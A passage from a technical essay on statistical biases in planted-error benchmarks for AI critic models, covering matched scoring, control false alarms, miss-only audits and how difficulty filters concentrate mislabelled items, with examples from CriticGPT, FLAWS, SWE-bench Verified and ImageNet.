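Matched scoring gives no credit for the other error, so the critic in the example scores 60%, its true recall on planted errors. This holds only if the critic can report any number of faults. If it can report only one per item, it has to choose in the 18% of items where it finds both errors. If it chooses at random, it will leave out the planted error in half of those items and score 51%.

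The main damage under matched scoring is to precision. Suppose a critic makes ten reports: six describe planted errors, two describe natural errors that were already in the work, and two are false. A tester who counts every unmatched report as false will calculate a precision of 60%, when the true figure is 80%. If u is the share of unmatched reports that are true,

true precision = measured precision + (1 − measured precision) × u.

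Here u is one half, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The correction to precision can be large when the original work has many unrecorded errors. In *PROBE*, at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched a recorded bug, but the panel confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports it could settle. At those rates, a measured precision of 8% corresponds to a true precision of about 85%.

This bias doesn't cancel in comparisons either. If a second critic reports the same six planted errors, no natural errors and three false ones, its precision is 67% by either count. The tester will rank it above the critic with a measured precision of 60%, although that critic made fewer false reports and found two more real errors.

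Non-error insertions instead inflate measured precision. If one of the six matched reports describes a planted "error" that isn't one, the tester counts a false report as true, and the first critic's real precision is 70%. In a test with both faults, the two mistakes partly offset each other, so the precision figure can look plausible.

### Effects on unedited controls

Pre-existing errors also distort the false-alarm rate that testers measure on unedited work, or controls, because the tester counts a report of a real error there as a false alarm. Suppose a fifth of the controls contain an error. A critic calls 5% of the correct controls faulty and 60% of the faulty ones. Its measured false-alarm rate is

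0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 16%,

more than three times its true rate. A weaker critic that also rejects 5% of the correct controls, but only 20% of the faulty ones, would measure 8% and look like the more careful of the two.

Mahmud's benchmark still contains one such control. Its specification gives the circuit's required output as a table. The reference module passes its simulation tests, but its output differs from the table for one combination of inputs. All 12 models rejected the module, which is correct according to the specification, but the benchmark counts the rejections as false alarms. These 12 barely affect the total of 325, but removing the module lowers Claude Haiku 5.5's false-alarm rate from 2 in 114 to 1 in 113.

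An inflated false-alarm rate also leads the tester to underestimate the critic's recall if they use it in place of f in the recall correction, because they subtract too much credit from the critic's score.

### Why auditing only the misses inflates recall

After a test, non-error insertions should be easiest to find among the items that a good critic missed. But a tester who removes only the ones found there will leave in the non-error insertions for which the critic got undeserved credit.

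Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 100 are non-error insertions, and a critic has a true recall of 80% and an f of 50%. The critic finds 720 of the 900 real errors and gets credit on 50 non-errors, so its measured recall is 77%, which is too low. The 230 apparent misses consist of 180 real errors and 50 non-errors. If the tester audits the misses perfectly and removes the 50 non-errors, measured recall rises to 770 out of 950, or 81.1%, which is slightly above the true recall.

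Mistakes in the audit make the problem worse. Suppose the tester judges 80% of the items correctly, about the accuracy reported for people who classify mutants by hand. Among the misses, the tester removes 40 of the 50 non-errors and wrongly removes 36 of the 180 real errors. The score rises to 770 out of 924, or 83.3%. Every real error that the tester removes by mistake is one the critic failed to find, so these mistakes can only raise the critic's score.

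If the same tester audits all 1,000 items without knowing the critic's answers, the tester's mistakes affect caught and missed errors at the same rate. The audit leaves 576 caught errors, 144 missed errors and 20 non-errors, half of which count as caught. The critic scores 586 out of 740, or 79.2%, close to the true 80% even though the tester threw out a fifth of the real errors.

Medical researchers call the selective version *discrepant analysis*. They retest only the patients on whom a new test and the reference test disagree. A retest can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody retests the agreements, so the new test's estimated accuracy can only rise. The review of diagnostic methods says researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because it produces biased estimates. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*,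 resolving the disagreements raised a new test's sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5% and its specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%. Some of these increases may be genuine, but the procedure can't show how much.

Mahmud's audit avoided most of this bias. It took place after the models had run, but it selected modules that failed very few simulation comparisons, contained delay instructions or depended on how the reference started up, not modules that the models had missed. Mahmud then removed all six pairs for every model, including the 13 verdicts that had counted as successes. Pooled recall would still have rounded to 95.7% if Mahmud had removed only the 59 misses, but the difference would have been larger if the models had called more of the equivalent modules buggy. Because of the selection criteria, a mislabelled module with many mismatches could still be in the set, and Mahmud acknowledges that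 the simulation tests don't cover every input.

A tester who has time to investigate only the misses can still report the findings without changing the score. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, for example, researchers examined the samples on which the panel and the reference method disagreed and published their findings, but calculated the panel's accuracy from the original results.

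## Why faulty items collect among the hardest cases

Testers often remove easy items because an error that every critic finds doesn't help them tell which critic is better. They usually run a critic on each item and keep the items it misses. But when a planted change isn't an error, a critic that correctly finds nothing wrong also appears to have missed it. The filter therefore keeps these non-errors along with the difficult bugs.

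### How a filter concentrates non-errors

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 50 (5%) are non-error insertions. A critic reads each item in three separate runs, called samples. It has an independent 80% chance of catching a real bug in each sample, and it never gets credit on a non-error.

A lenient filter keeps every item that the critic missed at least once. The critic has a 0.8³, or 51.2%, chance of catching a real bug all three times, so the filter keeps about 464 of the 950 real bugs (48.8%). It also keeps all 50 non-errors, which now make up 9.7% of the remaining items.

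A strict filter keeps only the items the critic missed all three times. The chance of missing a real bug three times is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The filter therefore keeps about 8 real bugs and the same 50 non-errors, so about 87% of the remaining items contain no error.

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the general result. If the filter keeps a share *a* of the non-errors and a share *b* of the real errors, then

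share of non-errors after filtering = ma / (ma + (1 − m)b).

In the example, *m* is 0.05, *a* is 1, and *b* is 0.488 for the lenient filter and 0.008 for the strict one. The share of non-errors rises whenever *a* is larger than *b*.

The denominator is the share of all items that the filter keeps. Since *a* can't exceed 1, a filter that keeps a fifth of the items can multiply the share of non-errors by at most five. A tester can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the critic.

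The table shows how the result depends on the critic's recall. All the figures start from 5% non-errors.

| Critic's recall in each sample | Keep items missed at least once in three | Keep items missed in a single sample | Keep items missed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.7% | 9.5% | 29.6% |
| 80% | 9.7% | 20.8% | 86.8% |
| 95% | 27.0% | 51.3% | 99.8% |

A rule that is safe with a weak critic can therefore do a lot of damage with a strong one. Even without a filter, anyone who studies a strong critic's misses is studying the items in the single-sample column. This is how six mislabelled modules could account for half the misses in Mahmud's hardware study.

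### Correlated samples and false credit

A critic's samples are rarely independent, because it catches some bugs easily and cannot catch others. In the extreme case, its recall is still 80%, but it always catches the same 80% of the real bugs, so the second and third samples add no information. Both filters then keep the same 190 real bugs and 50 non-errors, and non-errors make up 20.8% of what each one keeps.

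Correlation therefore makes the lenient filter worse and the strict filter better. A more realistic critic might always catch half of the bugs and have a 60% chance of catching each of the others. Non-errors would then make up 11.8% of the items the lenient filter keeps and 62% of those the strict filter keeps.

*FLAWS* gives a rough idea of how often a critic repeats its misses. In the last filter for easy errors, GPT-5 searched the edited papers for the 1,358 errors it had planted. It found 53% of them, and the researchers discarded those, leaving 632. When GPT-5 later took the finished test, it found 31% of the remaining errors, all of which it had missed before.

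If GPT-5's misses had been independent, it should have found about 53% again, and if they had repeated perfectly, none. The comparison is loose because the second time GPT-5 read the papers in a different format, wasn't told that anyone had altered them, and was scored more leniently. Any non-errors among the 632 would also have lowered the second figure.

Some non-errors drop out because the critic gets false credit for them. If the critic in the first example has a 20% chance of getting credit on a non-error in each sample, the strict filter keeps only about 26 of the 50, and non-errors make up 77% of the items it keeps instead of 87%. With a 60% chance, it keeps about 3, and they make up 30%. If the critic gets credit equally often on non-errors and real bugs, filtering doesn't change the share of non-errors.

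A model that filters its own insertions may "find" and remove some that aren't errors. The non-errors that remain will tend to be the ones whose supposed mistake the model can't work out from the text.

### A direct measurement

*Hard or Mislabeled?* measured this selection effect using incorrect image labels instead of planted errors. People who had relabelled 50,000 ImageNet pictures judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong. One standard classifier disagreed with the original label on about a quarter of the pictures, and 28% of those labels were wrong. All 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label on 1,892 pictures, and 61% of those labels were wrong.

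False credit was common here. Judging by the figures, at least one of the 66 classifiers chose the same wrong label for about four-fifths of the mislabelled pictures, leaving only about a fifth that no classifier matched. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled pictures went unmatched, so wrong labels were still more than five times as common among the unmatched pictures as in the full set.

Giving a model more attempts also gives it more chances of false credit. *ImageNet-Hard* kept pictures that a model failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. Another classifier, given the same crops, chose the original label on at least one crop for 78% of the mislabelled pictures whose labels it had first disagreed with. The researchers suggest that some crops framed an object similar to the one named in the label. A critic that can make many reports per item in a planted-error test likewise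 has more chances to match a non-error.

### The filters behind CriticGPT and FLAWS

McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT to confirm that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three samples. This is the lenient filter, and they didn't strictly enforce it. They report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for the research team as well as the critics.

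If the critic caught 80% of real bugs in each sample and the share of non-errors was small, the rule would have roughly doubled that share. The actual effect is unknown because the paper gives neither the critic's recall in that check nor the rate of non-errors. The team also updated the critic twice while collecting the bugs, so the same rule became stricter over time if each version was better than the last.

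*FLAWS* used a stricter filter. Before the search described above, a fresh copy of the model that had inserted the errors read each edit with its explanation and judged whether the error would be too easy for a language model to find. This reduced GPT-5's edits from 9,105 to 1,722.

Suppose 1% of the 9,105 edits were non-errors and all 91 passed such a filter. They would make up 5.3% of the 1,722 edits that remained. If the later filter also kept every non-error, the share would reach about 11%. These figures are an illustration, since nobody measured the share of non-errors before filtering. The non-errors are also unlikely to all survive, because a model that believes a false explanation may decide that the imaginary error is easy to find.

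The human check of *FLAWS* rejected 2 of 59 edits by GPT-5, so the true rate of invalid edits could be as high as about 10%. The illustrative 5% is possible, but 11% is doubtful. The check also provides no evidence that harsher filtering left more invalid errors. The first filter removed 81% of GPT-5's edits and only 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet the checkers rejected more of Gemini's (6 of 59). However, both samples are small, and GPT-5 may have made fewer non-errors before filtering.

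The filters may still have made the remaining errors harder to verify, because most of the errors they removed were easy to prove as well as easy to find. The researchers found that the removed errors were mainly trivial mathematical mistakes, direct contradictions, obviously unworkable methods and conflicts with well-known principles.

The location of the edits supports the same conclusion. About 16% of the GPT-5 errors confined to a paper's literature review survived the filters, compared with 3% of those that spanned the introduction, methods and results. An error that affects several sections probably leaves more evidence for both a critic and a human checker to find.

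### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

Faulty items also appear to collect among the hardest cases in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of Python issues whose tests Yu and colleagues strengthened. A model writes each fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. If a correct fix fails a flawed test, the benchmark counts it as a failure, just as a planted-error test counts a miss when a critic rightly accepts an inserted change that is not an error.

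OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that could reject correct solutions.

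In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

Three experts had reviewed each of the 500 problems before the benchmark's release, so such a high rate is surprising unless the flawed problems had collected among the failures. But OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, so the audit doesn't measure how strong the concentration is. If none of those 362 were flawed, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

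A filter based on failures also misses some flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had learned about the solutions in training. In one case, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced it. A tester who kept only the problems GPT-5.2 failed would have dropped these and assumed they were easy.

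OpenAI found more evidence of this when it audited a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, yet the best model reportedly passed 80.3%. If both figures are right, broken tasks that the model passed make up at least a tenth of the public set. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, which nobody would discover by looking only at failures.

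### Why testers still need difficult items

Difficulty filters are useful because strong critics get similar scores on easy tests. If one critic finds 97% of the errors in a 500-item test and another finds 98%, the difference is five items, which could easily be chance. *MMGist* (2026) shows that this problem has become common in benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. It tested 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, and the models' average accuracy was above 90% on almost half of the questions. Running those questions costs money and does little to separate the models.

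Many difficult items are also sound. All 12 models failed 695 of the questions, but manual checks confirmed a defect in only 27.8% of these. The ImageNet results are less encouraging. Of the pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 11% were the kind a difficulty filter is meant to find, with a correct label and a single labelled object that every classifier failed to name.

Results from CriticGPT are evidence that some hard planted bugs are real. Its critics caught the planted bug in about 54% of the cases where OpenAI's largest tampering classifier was most confidently wrong. A filter based on that classifier would have marked these cases as extremely hard. In the other 46%, the critics may have missed a real bug, or the edit may have done no harm.

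Faulty items don't necessarily change the results much. In *ImageNet-Hard*, 32% of the pictures from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring the models using the objects actually in those pictures changed the best model's accuracy by only 1 point and moved no model in the top ten by more than two places.

### How to keep the real errors

**Testers should verify the items again after filtering, because a filter can raise the proportion that are faulty.** If a sample of 300 with no faulty items shows that at most 1% of the full set is faulty, and a filter then keeps a fifth of the set, up to 5% of the remaining items could be faulty, since the filter may keep every faulty one.

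This check is still needed when the answers are created independently of the filter. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates difficult research questions and calculates each answer with a program. Its developers ran their difficulty filter with two different models, and the 89 questions kept by both had identical answers each time. They conclude that the choice of filter model doesn't determine which answers are valid, but the answers were bound to match because the filter never changes them. The filter can still change the share of wrong answers by choosing which questions to keep. Human reviewers judged 76% of the questions valid, and without a figure from before filtering, it isn't clear whether the filter contributed to the other 24%.

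Human review after filtering can help but isn't always enough. *ImageNet-A* consists of pictures that a classifier got wrong, from which people then selected clear pictures of single objects. An annotator who later relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels put the share of wrong labels at 10%, about the same as in ImageNet. *ImageNet-Hard* still had many wrong labels after 2,280 pictures with debatable labels were removed.

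**The best items to check first are those the critic misses in every sample.** In the first example, all 50 non-errors are among the 58 items that the critic missed three times, so a tester could find them without checking the other 942. If the critic had a 20% chance of false credit in each sample, it would miss only about half of the non-errors all three times, and the tester would also need to sample from the remaining items. Testers should use critics other than the ones under test for this, because removing items that a tested critic missed can inflate its recall.

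Another option is to keep items that the critic missed at least once but also caught at least once. In the example, this keeps 456 real bugs and excludes every non-error. If the chance of false credit is 5% in each sample, about 7 non-errors get through, or 1.5% of the items kept. The rule discards the 8 real bugs that the critic never caught, but the tester can restore any that a human confirms are real.

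Ideally, a person or a different model catches the error, since a critic can repeat its own misunderstanding. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, similarly requires two expert validators to answer each question correctly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model to check 165 questions from the set and flagged 6 (4%) as likely mislabelled.

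Testers can also measure how a filter changes the share of faulty items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* recommends that benchmark builders run their filter on pictures whose correct labels are known and report how many of the pictures it keeps are mislabelled. For a planted-error test, this would mean running the filter on verified bugs and verified harmless edits. If it keeps 20 of 100 bugs and 90 of 100 harmless edits, a test that starts with 5% harmless edits will end with about 19%.

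Testers should report recall separately for easy and hard items, with an estimate of m, the share of non-errors, for each group. Suppose a critic gets credit on 60% of the hard items. If 30% of all the hard items are non-errors and the critic never gets credit on them, its recall on the real hard errors is 0.60 / 0.70, or 86%. Correcting with the whole test's 5% non-error rate would give only 63%.
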